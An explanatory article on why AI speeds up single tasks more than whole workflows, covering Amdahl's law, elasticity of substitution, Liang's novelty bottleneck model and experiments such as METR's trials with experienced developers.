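# Why AI productivity gains shrink when human steps stay in a workflow

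## Workflows, human steps and how productivity is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools can speed up a single task much more than they increase the finished output of the whole job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that software developers who adopted successive AI coding tools saved 180% more changes to their code but published only 30% more releases. The usual explanation is that people still say what they want, and check and approve the result, and AI speeds up those steps much less or not at all.

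This explanation has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, AI adds little to final output as long as a person must do any part of the work. Final output means what leaves the whole process and goes into use, such as a software release or a treated patient. In the weak form, the gains are real but limited by how much of the work people still do, and that limit may be low or very high. Speeding up half the work may therefore be worth paying for if only the weak form is true, but a firm would gain almost nothing from it if the strong form is true.

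*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper by the economist Philip Trammell, presents a model in which automating the first few tasks in a closely linked cluster has "little or no effect on output", because doing one task makes a worker better at the related ones. Trammell's example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), is a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, and the programmer debugs unfamiliar code at half the old pace, the debugging takes as long as both jobs did before and AI saves no time. This result requires that doing one task makes the worker much better at the others, and in the same model automating the rest of the cluster raises output by more than automating the first few tasks did. The model therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that any human involvement, however small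 or unrelated, cancels the gain.

Other economic models imply only the weak claim. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's model, even unlimited automation of an early stage yields a finite gain when later stages need people, though that gain can still be large. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. The economist Joshua Gans treats this as one of two possibilities in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. The remaining tenth may expand to fill the day, with each worker far more productive, or the job may shrink and employ fewer people.

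If final output rose a lot while a person still approved everything, that would count heavily against the strong claim. A small rise is harder to interpret, because the weak claim also predicts one wherever people do most of the work. The evidence on both claims in later sections is most informative where a study reports how much of the work stayed with people.

### An example workflow

A workflow is the ordered set of steps that turns a request into output someone uses. A step is the smallest unit of work in it that a manager could give to a person or to AI. Take an analyst's report that needs ten hours of work without AI:

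| Step | Hours | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the question | 1 | A person |
| Gather the data | 3 | A person or AI |
| Draft the report | 4 | A person or AI |
| Check the draft | 1 | A person |
| Approve the report | 1 | A person |

The hours are invented round numbers. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar five-step example, in which a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings.

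AI can do the gathering and the drafting, which take seven of the ten hours. Specifying, checking and approving are human steps, meaning steps that still need a person's time. They may stay with people for different reasons. Mert Demirer, a co-author of both papers, told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that some of the remaining work consists of technical tasks that AI does not do well. Better AI could take over those tasks, but it would not remove the approval step if the law or a company's own rules require a named person to sign. Whatever the reason, a step becomes the bottleneck when its capacity limits the output of the whole workflow.

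The order of the steps matters as well as their length. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham compares teaching and tutoring, which involve much the same activities. A teacher prepares content in advance, so AI can take over a stretch of the preparation, but a tutor goes back and forth with the student, so AI can do little without interruption.

AI can augment, partially automate or automate a step. In augmentation, a person does the step or directly supervises it, and AI makes that person faster or better. For example, the analyst writes the draft and a tool suggests sentences. In partial automation, AI does the step but a person must check it, as when AI writes the draft and the analyst reads it through. In automation, AI completes the step, and no person works on it or checks its result. If AI gathers the data and passes them straight into its own draft, and the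 analyst looks only at the draft, then AI has automated the gathering.

Papers use different terms for work that AI does and a person must review, even when they share an author. Demirer, Musolff and Yang call this partial automation, while Demirer, Horton and colleagues call it augmentation. The person still spends time on the task, but less than before, because they read the output instead of writing it.

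Economists usually use "task" to mean a single step, but Demirer, Horton and colleagues use it to mean a block of consecutive steps that one worker takes on. A task-level gain is an improvement measured on one task, before its result passes through later steps.

### Four measures of productivity

Studies of AI and productivity report at least four different quantities, and a gain in one need not show up in another.

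Labour time per unit is the number of hours people work on each finished item, which is ten for the report without AI. Elapsed time runs from the request to the finished item and includes waiting. Suppose a client asks for the report on Monday and the manager approves reports only on Friday afternoons. If AI lets the analyst finish on Tuesday instead of Thursday, labour time falls, but the client still gets the report on Friday. The number of units finished per week rises only if people use the saved hours to make more and somebody wants more, so an office that needs one report a week will still produce one. Quality is how good each item is, and it depends partly on escaped errors, the mistakes that remain after checking and reach the user.

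*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that timed recruited developers as they wrote a small web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the developer types, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. The developers didn't have to wait for a colleague's approval, so labour time and elapsed time were about the same, unlike in most offices.

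A speedup is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, so 2× means half the time. Peng and colleagues measured a 55.8% cut in time, which is a speedup of about 2.3×. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) restates this result as a 55.8% productivity increase, which many readers would take as a speedup of only about 1.6×.

Field studies more often count finished items. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* summarises three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, which covered 4,867 developers and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. Cui and colleagues also estimated that Copilot increased weekly pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. These figures are far below the laboratory result but do not contradict it. Developers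 also spend much of their week on other work, so even a large speedup in writing code raises the weekly count by less.

Productivity findings also depend on what a study counts. *Evolving with AI* (2026) measured productivity by the number of characters developers typed. The monthly total grew by an average of 587 characters a month among AI users, against 75 among non-users. This is good evidence of more activity but weak evidence of more finished software, since a long program can do the same job as a short one. In the study's survey, 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had raised their productivity, but perceived gains can exceed measured ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites studies of early code completion tools that found modest or no measurable effects even though developers viewed the tools favourably.

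Most studies of AI coding tools measure speed or volume rather than quality, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, and those that look at quality disagree. Some find that developers work faster but produce worse code, or that AI-written code brings technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. One controlled experiment found no such problems when other developers later extended code written with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. With so little evidence on quality, studies could overstate the benefits of AI. If reviewers let more errors through to keep up, labour time, elapsed time and the weekly count can all improve while users get worse software.

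### Complements and substitutes

How much a gain at one step raises final output depends on how the inputs combine. A cheese sandwich takes two slices of bread and one of cheese, so someone with two slices of cheese can make at most two sandwiches, however much bread they have. Bread and cheese are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. White and brown bread are substitutes, because a cook who runs out of one can use the other. Drafts and reviewers' time look more like complements. If nobody has time to check the extra drafts, the firm sends out no more reports than before.

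Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much firms shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. With an elasticity of 0.25, if one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other, firms raise their relative use of it by only about 2.5%. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are used in fixed proportions, as in the sandwich. Inputs are called complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. For white and brown bread, it would be very high.

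When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, adding more of one while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a limit. At 1 or above, output keeps growing. The weak claim therefore requires an elasticity below 1 between AI's work and human effort, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate 0.25 for software. The strong claim also requires that the inputs be used in nearly fixed proportions and that human time already be in short supply, with no way to get more of it. That last condition fails if, for example, an analyst who no longer drafts can spend those hours checking.

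An estimated elasticity is also specific to how the work is organised. Demirer, Horton and colleagues distinguish the short run, when a firm uses AI within its existing jobs, from the long run, when it can also redesign those jobs. A short-run estimate may understate what AI can add in the long run.

### Origins of the idea

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, applied this reasoning to computers in 1967, long before it was applied to AI. Others had been saying for a decade that the next big advances would come from connecting many computers to work on a problem together. Amdahl (1967) replied that data management "housekeeping" made up about 40% of the instructions that computers executed, that this share had barely changed in ten years, and that the work appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought designers might halve this overhead but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size.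 The overhead alone would limit a machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors shared the rest of the work. The paper contains no equations, and the formula known as Amdahl's law came later. Its wording leans towards the strong claim, since Amdahl called effort spent on parallel speed "wasted" without nearly equal progress on the sequential part. The numbers fit the weak claim better, because they limit the gain but still allow a fivefold increase in speed.

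The economist Michael Kremer developed a related idea, about mistakes rather than time, in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The paper starts with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low temperature. In Kremer's model, every task must succeed for the product to have its full value, and quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

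Kremer also considers work done in stages. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared a canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. In such work, the most skilled workers end up in the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable work. Kremer was writing about people, but his argument gives one reason to expect human steps to survive longest near the end of a workflow, in checking and approving, as long as people do those steps more reliably than AI.

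Economists saw a version of the productivity puzzle with ordinary computers. In 1987, Robert Solow pointed out that firms were investing rapidly in information technology while the productivity statistics stayed sluggish. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) modelled AI as capital that replaces labour in a growing range of tasks. When automated and non-automated tasks are complements in such a model, even fully automating some of them brings only a finite gain.

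The tasks that hold output back are now called "weak links", which Jones and Tonetti define as a below-one elasticity of substitution among tasks. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person must still decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test.

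Work from 2026 applies the idea to single jobs and workflows. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), argue that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so adding up the tasks AI could do one by one overstates how many workers it will displace when those tasks are complements. Demirer, Horton and colleagues consider the order of the steps, because a firm's decision to give one step to AI depends partly on whether the neighbouring steps suit AI too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang used the weak-link argument to predict that the gain from AI should shrink from stage to stage between writing code and releasing it, a prediction they could check against developers' records.

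## The limit set by steps that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Let a job take one unit of time without AI, and let f be the share of that time that AI does not speed up. AI makes the rest of the job, 1 − f, go s times faster, so that part now takes (1 − f)/s. The speedup is then:

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, (1 − f)/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/f, which it can never exceed however fast the AI becomes. This is Amdahl's law. The formula roughly reproduces the limit of five to seven times that Amdahl gave in 1967. Halving the 40% share of housekeeping gives a limit of 1/0.2, or five times, and cutting it to a third of its size gives 7.5 times.

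In the ten-hour report, three hours stay human, so f is 0.3, and AI speeds up the other seven.

| Speed of AI on gathering and drafting | Hours for those steps | Hours for human steps | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no AI) | 7 | 3 | 10 | 1× |
| 2× | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 1.54× |
| 5× | 1.4 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.27× |
| 10× | 0.7 | 3 | 3.7 | 2.70× |
| 100× | 0.07 | 3 | 3.07 | 3.26× |
| Infinite | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.33× |

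The first doubling of speed saves three and a half hours. Going from 10× to 100× saves only 38 minutes, because at 10× the human steps already take up 81% of the remaining time. If the office instead cut one hour from the human steps at 10×, the report would take 2.7 hours. That is a 3.70× speedup, more than even infinitely fast AI could achieve with all three human hours left in place. In this example, once AI is more than 3.5 times as fast as the analyst, removing a human hour saves more time than doubling the AI's speed again.

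Amdahl's law therefore supports the weak claim. A limit of 3.33× still allows a large gain, and the law implies almost no gain only when people keep almost all of the work. If people still did nine of the ten hours of work, the limit would be 1.11×.

The law also holds for AI systems that work together. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) against a single agent. The speedups stayed within Amdahl's limit. Teams gained the most on tasks that split into independent pieces and almost nothing on tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another. The experiment varied the number of agents, not the amount of human work, so it supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how large f is in any workplace.

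Applying the formula to a workplace also requires assuming that the steps run one after another, that the mix of work stays the same, and that the human steps need all the hours people spend on them.

### Steps that overlap

The total of 6.5 hours at 2× assumes that the analyst waits while AI works. If AI needs no supervision, the analyst can specify the next report in the meantime, and spends only three hours on each one. The number of reports per week then depends on whichever takes longer, the AI's part or the analyst's. At 2×, the AI's part takes 3.5 hours per report, so the office's output rises to 2.86 times its original level. Above about 2.3×, the analyst becomes the bottleneck, and output stays at 3.33 times its original level however fast AI gets.

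Overlap lets an office reach the limit with fairly modest AI but does not raise the limit. Each client still waits at least 6.5 hours at 2×, because no one can check a report before it is written. A second analyst would allow twice as many reports without reducing the human hours in each one. The calculation also overstates the gain from overlap, because it leaves out the time people lose when they switch between jobs.

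### Doing more of what became cheap

The assumption of a fixed mix is harder to defend. Gustafson (1988) disputed it in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, using results from three physics simulations that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran on 1,024 processors. The serial part made up 0.4–0.8% of the work, so Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

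The algebra was sound, but Gustafson was measuring speedup on a problem that grows with the machine. People with a bigger machine usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, rather than the old one faster. The added detail increases the parallel work, while serial work such as loading the program stays about the same. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and calculated how long the larger problem would have taken on one processor. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) shows that both formulas can be written in the same form and differ in whether the split between serial and parallel work stays fixed as the machine grows.

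Suppose the analyst likewise keeps spending ten hours on each report, with three on the human steps and seven on gathering and drafting with AI that makes those tasks ten times faster. Those seven hours now produce what would have taken seventy without AI. The speedup is 7.3× by Gustafson's method and 2.70× by Amdahl's. But the client is unlikely to find the report 7.3 times as valuable, because it contains ten times as much data and text while the analyst still spends only an hour deciding what it should be about and an hour checking it.

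METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, gives a way to reconcile the two figures. It distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they choose once they have AI, and the increase in the value of what they produce. Amdahl's formula gives the first speedup and Gustafson's gives the second. The increase in value lies between them, provided people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task.

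In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other four writing four pull requests. AI then halves the time each pull request takes, so the engineer writes eight in the same four hours. The old set of tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new set would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41%. The gap between these gains widens quickly as AI gets faster. In a second example, where AI makes pull requests five times faster, the gains are 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks.

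Where the true gain falls within that range depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the general formula for a worker whom a large language model (LLM) speeds up on part of the job. With f as the share of time before AI that it leaves unaffected, the formula is:

gain in output = (f + (1 − f) × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

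At σ = 0 this reduces to Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a worker who splits time equally between two activities.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain when AI makes one half 10× faster | Gain with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.82× | 2× |
| 0.25 | 2.03× | 2.52× |
| 0.5 | 2.31× | 4× |
| 1 | 3.16× | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5× | No limit |

With fixed proportions, the worker moves time to the slower half of the work until the faster half takes only 9% of the day, and produces 1.82 times as much of both. With an elasticity of 1, the worker still spends half the day on each, and produces ten times as much of the faster half and the same amount of the slower half. Total output is then multiplied by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

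Amdahl's limit is therefore the lowest in the table. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which raises the limit from 2× to 2.52×, a fairly small correction. Economic forecasts also depend heavily on the assumed elasticity. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in American labour productivity if the elasticity between the tasks in a job is 1. The figure is 0.7–0.9 points at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.2–2.6 points at 1.5. The report's example of a bottleneck is a teacher who plans lessons faster with AI but spends as long as before in the classroom.

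Code output at Anthropic suggests that coding and other work there are not combined in strictly fixed proportions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time, fixed proportions would have let code output at most double, since contributors could only double their other work by spending the whole day on it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, infers an elasticity of substitution of at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times faster and that contributors now spent less than 17% of their time on it.

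That is higher than the 0.25 for software, but it relies on lines of code as a measure of output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may write longer code for the same function, and engineers may produce code they hardly need. Either would make coding look like a better substitute for other work than it is. After Kwa's rough allowance for longer code, the rise is still about 4.4×, more than double what fixed proportions permit. The evidence against strictly fixed proportions is therefore better than the evidence for any particular elasticity.

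People who shift towards tasks that AI speeds up can also overestimate their gains. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. This seems to fit sixteen hours of work into an eight-hour day, but the real gain is much smaller because Cunningham would not have spent eight hours on those reviews without AI. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", comparing it to a luxury car sold at the price of an ordinary one. A buyer who would otherwise have bought the ordinary car has not saved the difference.

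A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) fits this account. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are respondents' impressions, and METR recruited the sample largely through emails, which had a response rate of about 2%, and its own contacts. The gap between speed and value is more informative than either number because the same people estimated both.

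### Time spent and time required

Amdahl's formula also needs a value for f, which usually comes from records of how people spend their time. These records show how long a step takes now, which may be more or less time than it needs. For example, the law may require a manager to sign the report but not to spend an hour on it. If fifteen minutes is enough, the human steps need 2.25 hours and the limit rises from 3.33× to 4.44×. If instead the analyst has been skimming the draft and a proper check takes two hours, the human steps need four hours and the limit falls to 2.5×.

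A 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours and found that they spent 27% of the working day face to face with patients. Taking 27% as f gives a limit of about 3.7×. However, the observers did not test whether shorter visits would have served the patients as well. If half of the contact time was unnecessary, the limit would be about 7.4×. If some of the desk work, such as interpreting a test result, also needs a physician, the limit would be lower than 3.7×.

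Small errors in f, the share of the original work time spent on steps that AI does not speed up, matter most when f is small. Lowering f from 0.5 to 0.45 raises the limit from 2× to about 2.2×, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the limit from 10× to 20×. Forecasts that AI will do nearly all of a job therefore depend heavily on f, which nobody has measured well. An office could get a better estimate by comparing teams that reach the same quality with different amounts of human time. The team that used the least time would show that this amount is enough, but even less might also be enough.

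The estimate also depends on whether the time records date from before or after AI arrived. Human steps take 30% of the time in the original report and 81% once AI does the other steps 10× faster. The 81% is the right figure for estimating what still faster AI could add, but it would greatly understate the total gain since the start. The same applies to the share of time that people spend on the work AI speeds up. In Cunningham's calculations for fixed proportions, a 5× speedup raises output by 8.7% if the affected tasks took 10% of a worker's time before AI, and by 40% if they take 10% now.

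### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Amdahl's law takes f as given. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a model of why the human share might persist as AI takes on larger tasks. Gustafson's large speedups were possible because the serial part stayed about the same size while the problem grew. Liang assumes instead that the human part grows with the task. If a report doubles in length, approving it may still take an hour, but checking every figure will take about twice as long.

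Liang treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions, called atomic decisions. A share ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. How to format a table may be routine, for instance, while which competitors to compare may be novel. People must specify the novel decisions, and they also check the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces that AI can handle. Liang assumes that each type of work takes a constant amount of effort per decision on average:

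human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + breaking up) × E

Doubling the task then doubles the human effort. Better AI lowers the numbers in the brackets, and Liang notes that cutting their total from 1.0 to 0.1 would raise productivity tenfold. But effort remains proportional to E as long as any of the four terms is above zero. If all four are zero, the person only states the goal and accepts the result, and effort stays constant however large the task is. The model has no intermediate case, such as effort that doubles when the task becomes four times as large.

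The jump is less dramatic than it may sound, because it concerns how human effort grows with the size of the task. For a task of a given size, human effort falls smoothly as the terms in the brackets shrink. If only one decision in a thousand needs a person, human effort is still proportional to the size of the task, but a task of a thousand decisions needs a person for just one of them. The model therefore does not support the claim that AI adds little until the last human step disappears.

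As AI improves in Liang's simulations, most of the human work that remains is specifying novel decisions or checking. In one pair of simulations, 30% of decisions are novel. More capable AI that corrects most of its own errors cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, and 0.30 of the remaining 0.36 units go to specifying the novel decisions. In another, AI correctly infers 99% of what the person wants, and human effort is about 0.06 units per decision, of which checking takes 0.05.

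Adding people can shorten the elapsed time, but they have to coordinate. In Liang's example of a task with 5,000 decisions, AI that cuts the human work per decision tenfold reduces the shortest possible completion time only from 100 units to 55. Each person produces more for the others to integrate, so the best team size falls from 100 people to 18. Both results depend on Liang's assumptions about how much work coordination takes, which are not based on data.

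The conclusion that effort grows in proportion to the task follows directly from the assumptions, a step Liang calls "essentially bookkeeping". The first assumption is that decisions are roughly independent. In real projects, one choice often settles many others, as when a house style sets how every table should look, so effort could grow more slowly than the task. Liang also assumes that each decision is either novel or routine. Even if some decisions were partly predictable, effort would still grow in proportion to the task as long as each decision had some fixed chance of needing a person.

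The limit also assumes that someone must inspect a constant share of the output. Automated tests and formal proofs can make this assumption false, which is one reason to expect human effort to fall faster in programming and mathematics than in strategy or design. But Liang argues that a test can show that an answer is wrong without giving the AI information about what the person wanted.

The model also assumes that people know what they want at the start. Liang's example is an instruction to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. An owner with no other preferences could just check the revenue, but most owners would object to an app that was legally dubious or collapsed after six months. They may discover such preferences only when they see a proposal, and each preference adds to the human effort.

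Finally, the AI must not learn during the task. If it did, and novel decisions became rarer as the work went on, human effort could grow only with the logarithm of the task's size, so each doubling of the task would add the same small amount of effort. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, and calls the absence of a middle ground "the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong".

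Liang has not tested that prediction on real work. The simulations draw decisions at random from assumed probabilities and costs, so they were bound to show effort rising in proportion to the size of the task. Liang also cites field studies in which developers worked more slowly with AI or companies saw no faster delivery, but none of these measured the share of novel decisions or compared human effort across tasks of different sizes. Inferring that a task was novel because AI failed to speed it up would make the model impossible to refute. Liang's explanation of Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years has the same problem. Liang assumes, without measuring, that 90% of the work is routine and 10% is serial insight, which gives a limit of 10×.

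To test this directly, researchers could rate the novelty of tasks in advance, give people small and large tasks with the same rating, and record how many minutes people spend specifying, checking and correcting each one.

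## Measured gains on tasks that a person still completes

Few experiments record how many minutes people spend specifying a task for AI and checking and correcting its output. Researchers more often give some people an AI tool, withhold it from others, and compare how long a task takes or how much each group finishes. The people in these studies still hand in the result themselves, so the comparisons test, for single tasks, the strong claim that AI adds little whenever a person does part of the work. If that were true, the two groups would take about the same time.

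### Early experiments with chatbots and code completion

The best-known results come from tools that are now several generations old, so they are not a guide to current AI. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had professionals do short writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues timed developers building a small web server. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer.

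Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support agents while a company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies, and compared agents who got the tool earlier with those who got it later. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants tasks that the AI model GPT-4 did well, and others a task they had chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Ethan Goh and colleagues asked physicians to reason through written patient cases. The consultant and physician studies were randomised trials.

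*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) restates many of these results with the change in time next to the change in quality. The table does the same.

| Study | People | AI tool | Time or output | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | ChatGPT, 2023 | 40% less time | Grades 18% higher |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 developers | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 55.8% less time | Success rate 7 points higher, not significant |
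| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more completed tasks | Tracked only by whether code compiled |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | About 5,000 support agents | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 | 14% more problems solved per hour | Better for less skilled agents, slightly worse for the most skilled |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tasks GPT-4 did well | 385 consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 25% less time | Scores 30–34% higher |
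| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, task GPT-4 did badly | 373 other consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 18–30% less time | 14–25 points more wrong answers |
| Goh and colleagues | 92 physicians | GPT-4, 2023–24 | 119 seconds more per case | Scores 6.5 points higher |

By Amdahl's law, these times put a rough upper limit on the share of the work that AI did not speed up. Peng and colleagues' developers finished in 44% of the usual time, so that part can have taken at most 44% of the original time. For Noy and Zhang's writers, the limit is 60%. The estimates are imprecise, particularly for Peng and colleagues, whose 95% confidence interval runs from a 21% to an 89% cut in time, or a speedup of 1.3× to 9×.

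In the laboratory-style experiments, the measured time included any checking that participants chose to do before handing in their work, but not checking by anyone else. Participants also had little to lose if they skipped their own checks. The consultants' results show how much this can matter. On the task that GPT-4 did badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and 70.6% were right. A third group, which also received an overview of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% were right. This group would have ranked first if the study had recorded only time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the task to find such a failure, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet one in ordinary work.

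The physicians showed the opposite pattern, taking about two minutes longer per case with GPT-4 but reasoning better. In a study of speed alone, this would count as a loss. Whether the better reasoning justifies the extra time depends on the case. The trial used written cases, so it could not show whether patients would have received better treatment.

In customer support, less skilled agents solved about 30% more problems per hour with AI and solved them better, while the most skilled gained little or no speed and their quality fell slightly. Cui and colleagues similarly found that Copilot significantly raised the output of recent hires and junior developers at Microsoft, but not of longer-serving and senior ones. Senior developers often review what junior ones write, so if AI mainly helps juniors, it creates more code to review without giving the reviewers more time. This is an inference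 from who gained, because the trials did not measure reviewers' time.

Cui and colleagues' often-repeated figure of 26% is also imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. It applies to developers who used Copilot, so the average gain across everyone with access was smaller. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered the tool signed up in the first two weeks, and at all three companies 30–40% never tried it. The Microsoft trial ended in May 2023 because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted them too. Three years later, a worse version of the same problem undermined an attempt to measure the effect of much better AI.

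### METR's trials with experienced developers

The most widely discussed result in this literature is a slowdown, reported in METR's 2025 paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the mature open-source projects they worked on. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

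Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had forecast a 24% time saving before they started, and afterwards they still thought AI had saved them 20%. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives their expected speedup as 20–24%.

METR's result is compatible with Peng and colleagues' 55.8% because the two groups of developers did very different work. Peng and colleagues' developers wrote a small program from scratch. METR's developers already knew their code well, which probably left AI less to speed up, and they had to fit each change into a large project with its own standards. METR did not design the trial to measure how much of the result came from these conditions and how much from the weakness of the AI models of the time.

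For 230 of the tasks, developers also recorded how long they spent fixing their code after a colleague had reviewed it. Lijo calculates an average of 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 minutes without. The difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no evidence that developers spent longer with AI because they wrote cleaner code.

#### How the choice of average changes the result

Lijo's October 2026 re-analysis shows that the same 246 tasks also yield a 24% slowdown when measured by the total hours developers spent. METR's 19% comes from comparing geometric means, which describe the typical proportional change.

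Suppose two tasks take an hour each without AI, and with AI one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours. The geometric mean shows no change because the halving and doubling cancel out, but the total time rises 25%, from two hours to two and a half. METR's data show a milder form of this pattern, because the times with AI were more spread out than the times without it. The 24% figure would be more useful to a manager who pays for hours, and the 19% figure to a developer who wants to know what to expect on a typical task.

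Both figures adjust for a chance difference between the groups, since developers had expected the tasks in the AI group to take longer. Without that adjustment, the slowdown is 23% by the geometric mean and 34% by total hours. METR had reported the 34% figure itself. Because all the data come from 16 people, Lijo also applied a statistical method suited to small groups. With that method, the interval around the 19% figure runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect.

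An average also doesn't show how often AI helped. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long that task would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI slows developers down on most tasks.

#### Developers who refused to work without AI

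METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (February 2026) reported that they no longer trusted the trial's results. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

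Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but METR (2026) thinks both probably understate the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and those who stayed out of the study were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

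Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save half the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven, an average saving of 18.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5%. Some developers also failed to finish tasks once they learned that they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If people abandon the tasks that take longest by hand, working without AI looks faster than it is.

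METR caused part of the problem itself by cutting developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how much time the task had taken.

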